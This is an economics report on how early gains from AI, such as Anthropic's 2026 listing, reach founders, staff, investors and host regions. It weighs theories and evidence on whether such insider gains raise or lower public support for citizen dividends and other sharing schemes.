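# Insider Gains from AI and Public Support for Sharing Them

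## Who receives the first gains from AI, and what sharing them would mean

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, priced its first public sale of shares at $83 each on November 18, and by the next day nearly all of its about 5,300 employees were millionaires on paper. Seven weeks earlier, Alaska had begun sending $1,200 to every eligible resident under a programme that shares the state's oil wealth (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

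Unlike Anthropic's money, which went to people with a stake in the company, Alaska's went to people because they lived there. Economists and politicians have suggested payments like Alaska's to share the gains from AI. These proposals raise the political question of whether seeing a few thousand people get rich first makes the public more supportive of a scheme for everyone else, or convinces people that no such scheme would ever be honest.

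### Four routes to the early gains

The largest personal fortunes have come through shares and options. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. Young companies are short of cash, so they pay part of their wages in options, and the holder gains the difference if the shares rise. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, so each option was worth about $80 at the listing price. Control of a company can be separate from wealth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it lists, provides for a single special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters but no claim on profit. A scheme that distributes only income would leave the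 founders' voting control unchanged.

Profit-sharing contracts pay employees a fixed fraction of company profit, so they reach a whole workforce and not just the people who joined early. SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips used in AI systems, agreed in 2025 to pay its staff 10% of annual operating profit for ten years, with no cap on individual bonuses. Based on profit forecasts, Gioino (2026), in *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants*, puts the average 2026 payout for 35,000 workers at more than $460,000. But the employees own nothing that will keep its value in a bad year. Samsung, a rival chipmaker, paid no performance bonuses in 2024 after its chip unit lost money.

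Outside shareholders put in cash instead of work. The venture fund Sound Ventures invested $435 million in Anthropic, and Cameron values that stake at around $7 billion, roughly sixteen times as much. Anyone can in principle buy shares, but few people own many. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient for US holdings of public stock exceeds 0.9. The coefficient runs from 0, where everyone holds the same amount, to 1, where one person holds everything. For US income before redistribution, it is 0.42. Ownership of technology start-ups, where the large early returns arise, is even more concentrated than ownership of public stock.

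The last group is host regions, the towns, counties, provinces or countries where the plants and data centres stand. Landowners sell or lease sites, and governments collect tax. Gioino reports that Samsung and SK hynix together could owe more than 100 trillion won in corporate tax for 2026, about $67 billion at the exchange rate in the same article. When a boom pushes receipts above the budget forecast, the excess is surplus tax revenue. Alaska's 2026 payment included $200 of this kind, which the journalist Sabbatini traces to oil prices far above what the state had predicted. The government already holds this money, so it can distribute it without a new tax. Kim Yong-beom, South Korea's presidential policy chief, fell back on this point in May 2026 after his suggestion of an AI dividend for citizens frightened investors. However, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts communities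 with higher utility bills among the groups that AI harms directly, so a host region can be both an insider and a loser.

Most people are not on any of these routes. In the model from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers who build AI gain the most, workers whom AI makes more productive also gain, and workers whom AI can replace lose.

### Rent, windfall and capture

A government could take an early gain without changing what anyone does only to the extent that the gain is economic rent, meaning income above the minimum needed to keep a worker, investor or resource in its present use. The idea goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who applied it to farmland in 1817. *Ricardo*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, explains that grain sells at one price whether it comes from good or bad land, but good land grows it more cheaply, and the landlord can claim the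 difference as a surplus. The notes apply the same reasoning to a film star whose next best job would pay far less.

Suppose an AI company pays an engineer $900,000 a year, and her best alternative job pays $300,000. The $600,000 difference is rent, or pay beyond what it takes to keep her. A tax of $200,000 on the AI job would leave her with $700,000, still much more than she could earn elsewhere, so she would keep working as before.

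Risk makes this harder. Suppose instead that she joined when the company was new, for $200,000 a year plus some shares, and stayed four years, giving up $400,000 compared with the alternative job. If the shares had a 5% chance of being worth $8 million and were otherwise worthless, their expected value was also $400,000. The deal therefore contained no rent when she joined, even though she is $7.6 million ahead if the shares are worth $8 million when the company lists. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) use the same distinction in *The Windfall Clause*. Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options in 2005 that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, and they judge the grant appropriate based on its value when the company made it. Much of the disagreement over whether AI staff deserve their fortunes may depend on whether people value the shares when they were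 granted or when the company lists.

"Windfall" is a looser word, meaning a large gain that exceeds what its recipients expected or needed in order to do the work. The engineer's $8 million is a windfall even if none of it was rent when she joined, because on average she expected $400,000. O'Keefe and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for profits that a firm could not earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. They propose that AI companies pledge to give away a rising share of such profits once a firm's profits pass 0.1% of world output, currently somewhat more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic is far below that threshold. Cameron quotes Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford management professor, who says it has "only just started making an operating profit". Had Anthropic signed the pledge, it would have owed nothing from the listing. Share prices rise on expected profits, so insiders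 can sell long before there are any profits to share.

Insiders are those whose position gives them an early claim on the gains, such as founders, employees, early shareholders and host regions. Insider capture means that insiders take a large part of a windfall before any wider claim is settled. The term describes who gains first and does not imply wrongdoing. On June 1, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Anthropic was by then preparing to go public, and an average option price of $2.91 suggests that its staff had held most of their options for some time.

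A benefit-sharing scheme is a standing arrangement that pays part of a gain to people who have no job, share or land in the business. One example is a citizen dividend, an equal cash payment to every resident or citizen from a common source of income. The SK hynix bonus doesn't qualify because only staff receive it. Growiec and colleagues survey many other proposals, including a universal basic income, "universal basic capital" (everyone gets a stake in productive assets as well as, or in place of, cash), and taxes on capital, computing power, robots and tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. The taxes are ways to raise money, so each still needs a decision about who gets it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* separates payments to people whom AI has harmed, such as authors whose books went into training, from general spending on things like education and retraining, and the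 two naturally attract different supporters.

### Three measures of legitimacy

An arrangement has legitimacy when people believe it was set up fairly and should be kept, even if they would gain from ending it. The last condition is the hardest to meet. An Alaskan who likes the yearly payment from the state's fund but would break up the fund for one very large cheque does not meet it.

Political scientists developed the idea of legitimacy for governments. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, treat it as a sense of obligation to obey, distinct from actual obedience, and trace it to trustworthy government and fair procedures. They tested this on survey data from Africa. The idea is hard to apply to a dividend, because nobody has to be persuaded to accept a cheque. A sense of obligation matters for those who pay into the fund and those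 who could vote to divert its money. Levi (2019) adds that trustworthiness may be necessary for legitimacy but is never sufficient, so an office that pays every cheque on time could still be running a scheme that most people think unfair.

Researchers therefore have to distinguish three things. The first is how much redistribution people want, which surveys usually measure with a general question about whether government should reduce differences in income. The second is whether people trust a particular scheme, meaning that they expect the money to arrive and don't expect politicians or insiders to divert it. A voter can want far more redistribution without trusting any available scheme to deliver it. The third is whether the scheme survives changes of government, which has to be judged from laws and budgets rather than opinions.

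Alaska has paid its dividend since 1982, under governors of both parties, but the amount has become something to bargain over. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the 2025 payment was the smallest ever after inflation, and that the governor had proposed about $3,900.

### Two rival hypotheses

On one view, capture undermines sharing. Insiders gain the money and the motive to resist a wider claim, and everyone else concludes that the game is fixed. A related worry concerns the state. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a tax on tokens, argues that a government living off AI revenue would stop needing its citizens, as governments living off oil do. That is one version of the resource curse, the disputed finding that oil and mineral income often goes with weaker growth or government. (The paper also has most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman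 living in abject poverty, which is wrong, though the point about incentives does not depend on it.)

On the other view, public support for sharing the gains from AI grows when insiders capture them first. A dividend from AI is an abstraction until some people get rich. Then people who got nothing can see who gained, how much, and what they might have had a part of. O'Keefe and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that sharing gains automatically would lower popular pressure for drastic responses, which implies that the pressure builds when gains are not shared.

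| Measure | If capture undermines sharing | If capture builds support |
|---|---|---|
| How much redistribution people want | No rise, or a fall, after people learn of insiders' gains | A rise, strongest among those who gained nothing |
| Trust in a particular scheme | Lower trust in the same scheme where insiders took their gains first | Equal or higher trust, above all where the insiders' gains pay for it |
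| Survival across governments | Fewer and smaller schemes after a capture, and earlier repeal | Schemes that start after a visible windfall, and that later governments of other parties keep |

Insider capture could easily make people want more redistribution but trust every means of carrying it out less. The likely result would then be demands for a one-off levy and little enthusiasm for a permanent fund. Fore (2026) reports in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* that Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, called for changes to the tax code after the Anthropic listing. His call is evidence, from one politician, of an appetite for redistribution, but not of whether Americans would trust a public fund with the proceeds.

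Comparing places can also mislead, because a bigger windfall gives insiders more to take and governments more to share. Rich oil provinces may therefore show both a lot of capture and generous schemes, even if capture does nothing to help the schemes. A fair test compares windfalls of similar size that differ in how much insiders took, or when they took it. Policy feedback, the way an existing policy changes what voters want and who organises to defend it, further complicates the comparison. Dividend recipients will defend a dividend, but workers with a profit-sharing contract will also defend their contract, and whichever group organises first has an advantage.

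### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments come closest to isolating a cause. A researcher can tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about insiders' fortunes, then compare the two groups' answers. But the answers have no consequences for participants, and a twenty-minute survey can't show whether a scheme would survive a change of government.

Only funds that have run for decades can show whether the idea lasts. There are few of them, and researchers pay more attention to the ones that lasted, so the famous cases probably make the idea look better than it is. Britain's and Russia's sales of state companies follow the relevant order, with insiders gaining first and the public responding afterwards, but each is a single country where much else was changing.

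Statistical studies of oil and minerals cover many places over long periods. World prices change for reasons that have little to do with local politics, which helps these studies separate cause from coincidence. But most of them measure growth or the quality of government, not what voters think of sharing. The state also usually owns the oil in the ground, whereas a government has no comparable prior claim on an AI company's main assets, which are its staff, software and chips.

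Company records show, within limits, who holds what. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the holdings of Anthropic's employees at $232 billion. Fore's figure of about $433 billion includes the seven cofounders and uses the closing price on the first day. Neither figure measures how the public reacted. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 do show reactions to AI money in particular, but the people involved are bargaining. Samsung's unions asked for 15% of operating profit, and an opening demand is a poor measure of what members think is fair.

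Formal theory can show which assumptions would make capture raise support and which would make it lower support, but not which assumptions are true. Some models also leave out voters. Growiec and colleagues, for example, deliberately leave people's preferences unspecified, so their framework traces where the income from AI would go but does not predict how anyone would vote.

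## Why gains for a few might raise or lower support for sharing

In most countries more than half the people earn less than the average, because a few very high incomes pull the average up. A majority would therefore gain from a tax that takes the same share of every income and pays the proceeds back in equal amounts. On this reasoning, support for sharing should grow when the rich get richer. Theories that predict the opposite are based on people's hopes or on what insiders do to protect their gains.

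### The median voter's arithmetic

In the model in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981), the voter with the median income decides the tax rate. If this voter wants a higher rate, so does everyone poorer, and together they make a majority. This voter stops short of taxing everything away because people work less as the tax rises, which leaves less income to share.

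A simplified version gives the result in a few lines. Call the tax rate t, the mean (average) income M and the median income m. A tax with no side effects would raise tM per person. Suppose that the tax wastes (t²/2)M of this, so that the government can hand out (t − t²/2)M to each person. The median voter ends up with

(1 − t)m + (t − t²/2)M

Per unit of increase, a small rise in the tax rate costs her m and brings her (1 − t)M in extra payment. She wants the rate to rise until the two are equal, at t = 1 − m/M.

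Suppose the median earner makes 80 and the mean income is 100. She prefers a tax rate of 20%, at which she pays 16, receives 18 and ends up with 82. If gains at the top raise the mean to 110 while she still earns 80, her preferred rate rises to about 27%, and she ends up with about 84.1.

Her preferred tax rate rises by seven points, but getting that increase would barely change her income. If the rate stayed at 20%, the larger pool of income would still raise her payment to 19.8 and leave her with 83.8, so the extra seven points are worth only 0.3 to her. A voter in a country with no scheme would gain much more, going from 80 to 84.1. On this arithmetic, early AI fortunes should do more to start schemes than to enlarge existing ones.

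This argument depends on the tax reaching the gains. Meltzer and Richard's model has no capital, so all income comes from work, whereas the largest AI fortunes are in shares. They point out that a pensioner with a lot of property income would back taxes on wages and oppose taxes on property, and a saver whose pension holds technology stocks might feel the same way. But a tax that fell only on AI insiders would cost the median voter nothing, so she would want whatever rate raised the most money. Insiders' gains from AI should therefore raise support for sharing, especially for schemes that insiders pay for.

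The evidence for the median voter model is poor. In *Fairness and Redistribution*, Alesina and Angeletos (2005) report a pre-tax Gini coefficient of 0.385 for the United States and 0.291 for western Europe, yet government takes up about 30% of output in the United States and 45% in Europe. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government* used data on US states from 1979 to 1991 and found little sign that redistribution grows with inequality. *On the Size of US Government* gives the model some support, because a version that follows voters over time, fitted to postwar US data, comes quite close to the actual size of transfers. But matching the level of transfers in one country is an easier test than showing that transfers rise with inequality, which is what matters here.

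Even a correct model of this kind would explain only how much redistribution a majority votes for. Meltzer and Richard note that nearly everyone except the decisive voter would prefer a different tax rate from the one chosen, so a scheme could run for decades without legitimacy.

### Luck, effort and connections

One reason inequality and redistribution might not move together is that voters care how the rich got their money. *Inequality and the Size of Government* (Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro, 2017) responds to the model's failures by separating inequality by source. Alesina and Angeletos had already built a model that splits each person's income into a part from talent and effort and a part from luck, which also covers corruption, rent seeking and theft. Voters in their model dislike any gap between what people get and what they deserve.

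A flat tax with equal payouts reduces undeserved differences in income, but it also reduces the differences people earned. If voters cared only about fairness, and taxes didn't change how much people work, the best tax rate would equal the undeserved share of the variance in incomes (a measure of how spread out they are). Suppose the variance is 400, of which 300 comes from talent and effort and 100 from luck. The best rate is then 25%. If AI adds another 100 and people put it down to luck, the undeserved share becomes 200 out of 500, and the best rate rises to 40%. If they put it down to talent and effort, the share becomes 100 out of 500, and the best rate falls to 20%.

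So the same rise in inequality can raise or lower the tax people prefer, depending on how they interpret the insiders' fortunes. People could plausibly see an early engineer at an AI company as a hard worker with rare skills or as someone who got lucky. Alesina and Angeletos leave open why societies accept some inequalities and reject others, so their model can't predict which view people will take. Researchers have tried to find out through experiments, and this report covers their results with the other survey evidence.

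The attitudes they report fit the model. In the World Values Survey, 60% of Americans but only 29% of Europeans believed that the poor could become rich if they tried hard enough. Across 29 countries, governments spend more on social programmes where more people think income depends on luck. Beliefs could affect spending or spending could affect beliefs, and the model includes both effects. If people expect high taxes, they put in less effort, luck then accounts for more of the remaining inequality, and high taxes look fair. Two countries with the same people and technology could therefore end up with different tax levels and different beliefs about luck.

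Di Tella and Dubra (2013), in *Fairness and Redistribution, a Comment*, showed by example that two regimes can arise in this model even if luck plays no role. Alesina, Angeletos and Cozzi (2013), in a reply also titled *Fairness and Redistribution*, restate the model's central claim that demand for redistribution falls as effort and talent account for more of inequality. For AI gains, that claim matters more than the number of regimes. A bigger problem is that the model treats chance and corruption as the same thing, because people who see others get rich by chance may react quite differently from people who suspect corruption.

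### The hope of being next

Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, describe two nearly opposite reactions to other people's gains. They imagine a driver stuck in the left lane of a tunnel where both lanes run in the same direction. When the cars in the right lane start to move, the driver cheers up, expecting the left lane to move soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, the driver starts to "suspect foul play" and may eventually cross the line between the lanes.

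The early, hopeful stage is the tunnel effect. People who see their neighbours get rich take it as a sign that they may get rich too, and they tolerate the inequality while that hope lasts. They can hope for the same luck if they think the neighbours were lucky, but they have no such hope if they think the neighbours had connections. A windfall that looks like pure chance would therefore raise support for sharing in Alesina and Angeletos' model but delay it in Hirschman and Rothschild's.

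Much of the evidence in the article comes from Latin America. In a survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas in February 1961, nearly half the residents said their own situation had worsened over five years, and another three in ten said it was much the same. Most still said that industrial growth had benefited people like them, and pointed to the jobs others had found.

The mathematical appendix models how contentment changes over time. One group's income grows at a steady rate while the second group's income stays flat and its hope of catching up fades at a rate h per year. Without envy, the second group's contentment rises for 1/h years (four years if h is 0.25) and then sinks back to where it started. Envy makes the peak come sooner and the eventual fall much deeper. The reversal requires only the passage of time, so a survey taken soon after an AI company goes public could find contentment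 that won't last.

The tunnel effect depends on people believing that they could gain too. Hirschman and Rothschild expect it to be weak where the gains go to one ethnic group or region, or to foreigners. Most countries have no leading AI company of their own, so their publics are watching foreigners get rich and should lose patience early. Workers who expect AI to replace them may never feel hopeful, because they see other people's gains as a sign of their own decline. Hirschman and Rothschild also discuss this reaction and describe the balance between hope and fear as a "knife's edge".

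This flexibility is also the theory's weakness, because it fits calm, anger or one followed by the other. Hirschman and Rothschild concede that rulers get no warning before people become angry. To test the idea, a researcher would have to ask people what they expect for themselves before asking what they think of sharing, then follow the same people for years.

Bénabou and Ok (2001), in *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution*, ask whether a majority could rationally oppose sharing because of the income it expects in the future. They need three conditions. The policy must last into the future, voters must not mind risk too much, and people who are poorer than average now must expect to be richer than average later. Their example uses numbers close to the American income distribution. Families earn $16,000, $36,000 or $91,000, and the mean is about $42,000, so 77% of families are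 below it. A child from a middle family has a 31.5% chance of reaching the top group and a 38.5% chance of falling to the bottom one. The top income is so high that the child's expected income is still about $45,600, above the mean. Middle and top families make up 67% of voters, and all of them would expect to lose from sharing the next generation's income.

The prospect of higher income probably doesn't turn most voters against redistribution, because they dislike risk. Using US family data for 1969 to 1986, Bénabou and Ok estimate that 64% of people had below-average incomes, but that 51% could expect above-average incomes about twenty years later. When the estimates allow for even a modest dislike of risk, the majority wants redistribution as insurance against bad luck.

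AI fortunes weaken the argument further. Bénabou and Ok note that a winner-take-all lottery gives nobody a reason to oppose sharing, because everyone's expected income equals the average. Most people have at best a lottery-like chance of holding early shares in the next Anthropic. Hopes of moving up should therefore reduce support mainly among those with a realistic chance of getting such shares, like engineering students or people who can invest in start-ups. They have more reason to oppose a permanent scheme, which would take part of their own future gains, than a one-off levy on other people's gains.

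### Insiders with something to defend

A majority in favour of sharing may still lose. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups organise badly because each member gets only a small share of whatever the group wins, and gets it whether or not they helped. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise much more easily. By Compton's figure, Anthropic's employees hold $232 billion. A 10% levy on that would cost about 5,300 people an average of $4.4 million each. Shared among roughly 340 million Americans, it would bring in about $68 per person. Few people would campaign for $68, but an employee could sensibly spend a great deal to avoid the levy.

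The argument assumes that people take part in politics for personal gain, which is often untrue. Alesina and Angeletos cite bargaining experiments in which players give up money to punish offers they consider unfair. Meltzer and Richard raise a different objection, that voters can see that taxes have grown without knowing the details of every programme. By the same reasoning, people can notice that a company's staff have become millionaires without reading its prospectus.

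Olson's logic applies to a fund's spending as well as its taxes. Meltzer and Richard cite him among writers who portray taxpayers as the prey of small groups that want public money. A large AI fund would attract contractors, favoured regions and politicians with projects to fund. If Olson's logic holds, schemes will be rarer, smaller and easier to divert than the polls suggest, even if public support is high.

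Lindbeck and Snower (2000), in *Insiders versus Outsiders*, explain how some workers get a share of a company's rents. Replacing staff is expensive because a firm has to recruit and train newcomers, and the remaining workers may refuse to cooperate with anyone who takes a job for less. If replacing an employee costs $100,000, the firm will keep her even if she asks for up to about that much more than an equally good outsider would accept. Unions raise the cost by making it hard to replace anyone without replacing everyone, and they do best where firms have the market power to earn rents. Memory-chip plants seem to fit this description, which helps explain why chip workers could win profit-sharing contracts.

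For AI, this suggests that companies and their staff will divide the gains between themselves, with nobody representing outsiders. Insiders also have a reason to keep their numbers down. Lindbeck and Snower argue that insiders may push up the starting pay of recruits so that the firm hires fewer of them.

It's less clear that AI insiders can turn this bargaining power into political power. Lindbeck and Snower say that insiders often use their political influence to make replacing them even more expensive, but their insiders are ordinary employees, who make up most of the electorate in rich countries. AI insiders are too few to outvote anyone, so they would have to rely on money, lobbying or the threat to move abroad. High pay at AI companies may also have a simpler cause, competition between rival companies for the same few people. The theory covers pay and unemployment but not how the excluded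 vote, and they may well be the most enthusiastic supporters of a dividend.

### What keeps a scheme alive

People other than insiders also defend what they already have. Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes how a policy changes later politics by giving people resources and incentives, and by giving them information that shapes how they understand the issue. A citizen dividend would do both, because every resident would have a payment to lose and a regular reminder that some of the money is theirs. Alaska's dividend is the obvious case for checking this.

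Workers will defend their profit-sharing contracts too, so gains that insiders secure early could harm a later public fund that draws on the same profits, even where public support for sharing hasn't changed.

For feedback to work, people have to notice the benefit and know where it comes from. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), writing about Barack Obama's health insurance and banking laws, argue that scholars have paid too little attention to how fragile reforms can be. They call the power of reforms to remake politics "contingent, conditional, and contested". Jacobs and Mettler, writing about public opinion on the same health law in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, likewise expect feedback to be absent in some cases and offset in others. An AI dividend worth $68 would have few passionate defenders. One that followed technology share prices could fall when people needed it most.

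Who receives the money may matter as much as how much there is. In 1998 the sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued that benefits for everyone end up helping the poor more than benefits aimed at the poor. Garcia-Fuente (2021), in *The Paradox of Redistribution in Time*, summarises their reasoning. Targeted programmes redistribute more for each unit of money spent, but universal ones cause less conflict over who pays and who receives, so voters support much larger budgets. The budgets do have to be much larger. Paying $1,000 to everyone in the poorest fifth of the population costs $200 per resident, and paying $1,000 to everyone costs five times as much. (Most of the extra goes back to the people who pay for it.)

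Applied to AI, the argument favours an equal citizen dividend over compensation for particular losers, such as authors or displaced workers, because a dividend gives the middle class a reason to defend the scheme. But Korpi and Palme based their case on a comparison of countries, and in newer data covering more countries, the link between targeting and weak redistribution has nearly disappeared. Where total spending is high, targeted systems tend if anything to redistribute more. A compensation scheme for workers who lose their jobs to AI could therefore survive too, particularly if many people who still have jobs think they might lose theirs.

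## How much insiders take: patents, share registers and the Anthropic listing

How strongly voters react to early fortunes may depend on how large the insiders' share is and how widely it is spread among them. Researchers can measure both for small inventive firms using tax records, and can estimate them more roughly for AI companies from stock-market filings. Employees get a substantial share at both kinds of company, but much of it goes to people who joined early or are hard to replace.

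### What a valuable patent does for pay

*Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) used decisions of the US patent office to study how much of a windfall reaches a firm's staff. A patent gives a firm a temporary monopoly on an invention, a classic source of economic rent. The paper linked patent applications from 2000 to 2010 to the tax records of firms and their workers, then compared firms whose first application the office initially allowed with firms whose first application it initially rejected. This avoided two problems that make it impossible to measure the staff's share by comparing pay at more and less profitable companies. Profitable companies may hire people who would earn more anywhere, and a boom may raise pay across a whole industry.

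This comparison works only if the successful applicants weren't already doing better. Among firms that applied in the same year and field of technology, successful and unsuccessful applicants had similar finances and trends before the decision. A firm's size, revenue or profits barely helped predict the outcome.

Most patents earn little, so Kline and colleagues concentrated on the fifth of applications with the highest predicted value. They predicted value from the jump in listed companies' share prices when the patent office granted them patents, and from features of each application, such as how many countries the firm had applied in. Less valuable patents had no detectable effect on firms or pay. That supports the method, because if the patent office had simply favoured better-run firms, pay should have risen after minor patents too.

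A valuable patent raised a firm's surplus (its wage bill plus its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee per year. Average pay rose by about $3,700, so employees received roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar. The firm kept the rest to cover interest, tax, new equipment and its owners' return.

Employees did not share the 30 cents equally. People who already worked at the firm when it applied, and who stayed, gained about $7,800 a year, or 11%. For each extra dollar of surplus per employee, the average stayer's pay rose by 61 cents, or 48 cents excluding inventors. Starting pay did not change. Inventors gained $17,000 a year and other employees $2,000, according to *Employees See Wage Gains when Small Firms Win Patents* (2019), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Most of the money went to the top quarter of earners. Men gained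 more than women, which widened the gender pay gap by about $6,900, or 25%, according to Microeconomic Insights, a site that summarises economics papers.

Kline and colleagues interpret the extra pay as rent because staff became less likely to leave after a valuable patent, especially the better-paid half, whose earnings had risen most. If the money had only made up for longer hours or greater risk, it would have given them no new reason to stay. This explanation resembles Lindbeck and Snower's account of insiders. Replacing an experienced employee at these firms costs about as much as a recruit earns in a year, and Kline and colleagues estimate that existing staff capture about 73% of that cost in higher wages. A long-serving manager who had nothing to do with the invention could therefore earn more because of it.

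*The Creation and Capture of Rents* (van Reenen, 1996) counted major innovations by British companies between 1945 and 1983 and found that wages rose by about 2.9% for every 10% rise in quasi-rents, similar to the figure of about 3.5% from the US patents. Quasi-rents are roughly the revenue left after a firm has paid for materials and for labour at the going wage. Company-level data like the British data can't show whether innovating firms had begun to hire different people, but Kline and colleagues checked for this in the US data and found that it made little difference. In the British data, a firm's wages also tended to fall when a rival innovated.

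Neither study covers anything like a leading AI company. The median firm in the US sample had 17 employees. Kline and colleagues left out firms with more than $100 million in revenue and capped extreme values, so a few enormous payouts would barely affect their results. They also measured yearly earnings, which exclude unexercised stock options.

### What Anthropic's employees hold

Besides the 1.8 billion options that Anthropic's staff held at an average price of $2.91, Cameron counts more than 1.1 billion other awards, chiefly restricted stock units, which turn into shares once an employee has worked for a set period. At the $83 offer price, the arithmetic is

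Options: 1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) ≈ $144 billion

Other awards: 1.1 billion × $83 ≈ $91 billion

The total is about $235 billion, or an average of $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports slightly smaller counts from the final prospectus, with 1.774 billion options and 1.027 billion stock units. These are worth $232 billion before employees pay to exercise the options and about $227 billion after.

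Anthropic published totals and no breakdown by person, but hiring dates suggest that few employees hold anything close to the average. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, so more than four in five had been there for under two years. Options from 2023 or earlier cost an average of 52 cents to exercise, according to a Reuters report in The Queenslander, *Anthropic float a windfall for staff with stock options* (2026). Each of those options had gained more than $82. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, told Reuters that a very junior early recruit should do better than a senior one who arrived just before the listing.

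Hill estimates that 598 employees, not counting the founders, hold at least $100 million each, and that up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million. If so, the median employee has around $10 million, about a quarter of the average. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) cites a more conservative CNBC figure of at least 400 people with $100 million or more. These counts are model estimates, and only Anthropic could check them.

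The average also counts money that employees haven't earned yet. At the end of September, the options carried paper gains of $119 billion, of which $73 billion was on vested options, which the holders had worked long enough to exercise. If the same proportion applied at the offer price, vested options were worth about $87 billion. The rest of the $227 billion, about 60%, depended on people staying in their jobs, and included all of the stock units. A 10% levy on the vested options alone would raise about $26 per American, compared with $68 on the full sum.

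Dividing by current employees also overstates the average, because some of the options belong to former staff, but leaving out shares that employees already own outright understates it.

### Founders, Amazon and Google

The seven founders hold between 231 million and 244 million shares each, an unusually even split (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) estimates that each founder's holding was worth about $14 billion before the listing. At the offer price, each was worth about $19.9 billion.

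Amazon and Google, which both sell Anthropic computing power and compete with it, hold larger stakes than any person does.

| Holder | Shares or awards | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' options and stock units | 2.80 billion | $232 billion, before exercise costs |
| Amazon's shares | 1.94 billion | $161 billion |
| Amazon's unconverted notes | 1.54 billion | $128 billion |
| Google's shares | 1.77 billion | $147 billion |
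| Seven founders | about 1.7 billion | about $139 billion |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, calculates that the two companies invested roughly $51 billion, including $10 billion that Google paid at the offer price, and have a paper gain of about $260 billion. That gain leaves out some of Amazon's convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan. Including the remaining notes, the two companies' paper gain is about $385 billion, well above the $227 billion for the whole staff.

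Google and Amazon also gain from Anthropic beyond their stakes. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Those sums are revenue, so the suppliers' profit will be smaller. About 44% of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 went through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee.

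The outstanding shares, the employee awards and Amazon's notes add up to about 17.6 billion shares, worth $1.46 trillion at the offer price, which fits the $1.5 trillion valuation in the press. Founders and employees together hold about a quarter of that. That is not far from the 30 cents in the dollar at small patenting firms, but the resemblance may be a coincidence, because shares are a claim on future profits, whereas Kline and colleagues measured yearly income. Anthropic's staff also draw salaries on top of their shares.

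### Why the published totals differ

Press reports in the week of the listing put the wealth of Anthropic insiders at $232 billion, $350 billion and $433 billion. The $232 billion figure counts only employees' options and stock units, valued at the $83 offer price. Those awards were worth about $272 billion when the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. Adding about 1.7 billion founders' shares at that price gives roughly $433 billion. The founders' shares account for about four-fifths of the gap between the smallest and largest figures, and the rise in the value of the employees' awards accounts for the rest.

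Fore values staff equity at $350 billion after the shares fell back to around $88. But the holdings behind the $433 billion figure would still have been worth about $392 billion at that price, so the $350 billion must leave some shares out. The better comparison with $433 billion is $392 billion.

The investor Steve Rattner calculated that $433 billion was more than the combined wealth of the poorest third of Americans. That third is about 113 million people, so they would have less than about $3,800 each on average. Wealth means assets minus debts, and many people in the group have debts that cancel out most of what they own. The comparison therefore reflects how little the poorest third have as much as how much Anthropic's people gained. It also depends on the total used, since counting only the vested options would cut the $433 billion by four-fifths.

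A similar problem affects the claim that Anthropic has more people worth $100 million than London, Paris or Los Angeles. It compares Hill's estimate, which includes unvested awards before tax, with a wealth consultancy's estimate of residents' fortunes.

American households own well over $100 trillion, so even $433 billion is less than half of one percent of the total and barely moves the national average. In the median voter model, a change that small would hardly affect the tax rate that a majority prefers. If the Anthropic listing raises support for sharing, it will probably be because people can see the fortunes and have a view about whether the owners deserve them.

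### OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, may not list until 2027 or later, but its current and former employees already sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025. The private deal valued the company at $500 billion and took place without the publicity of a stock-market debut. Anthropic's existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in its offering, for about $2 billion.

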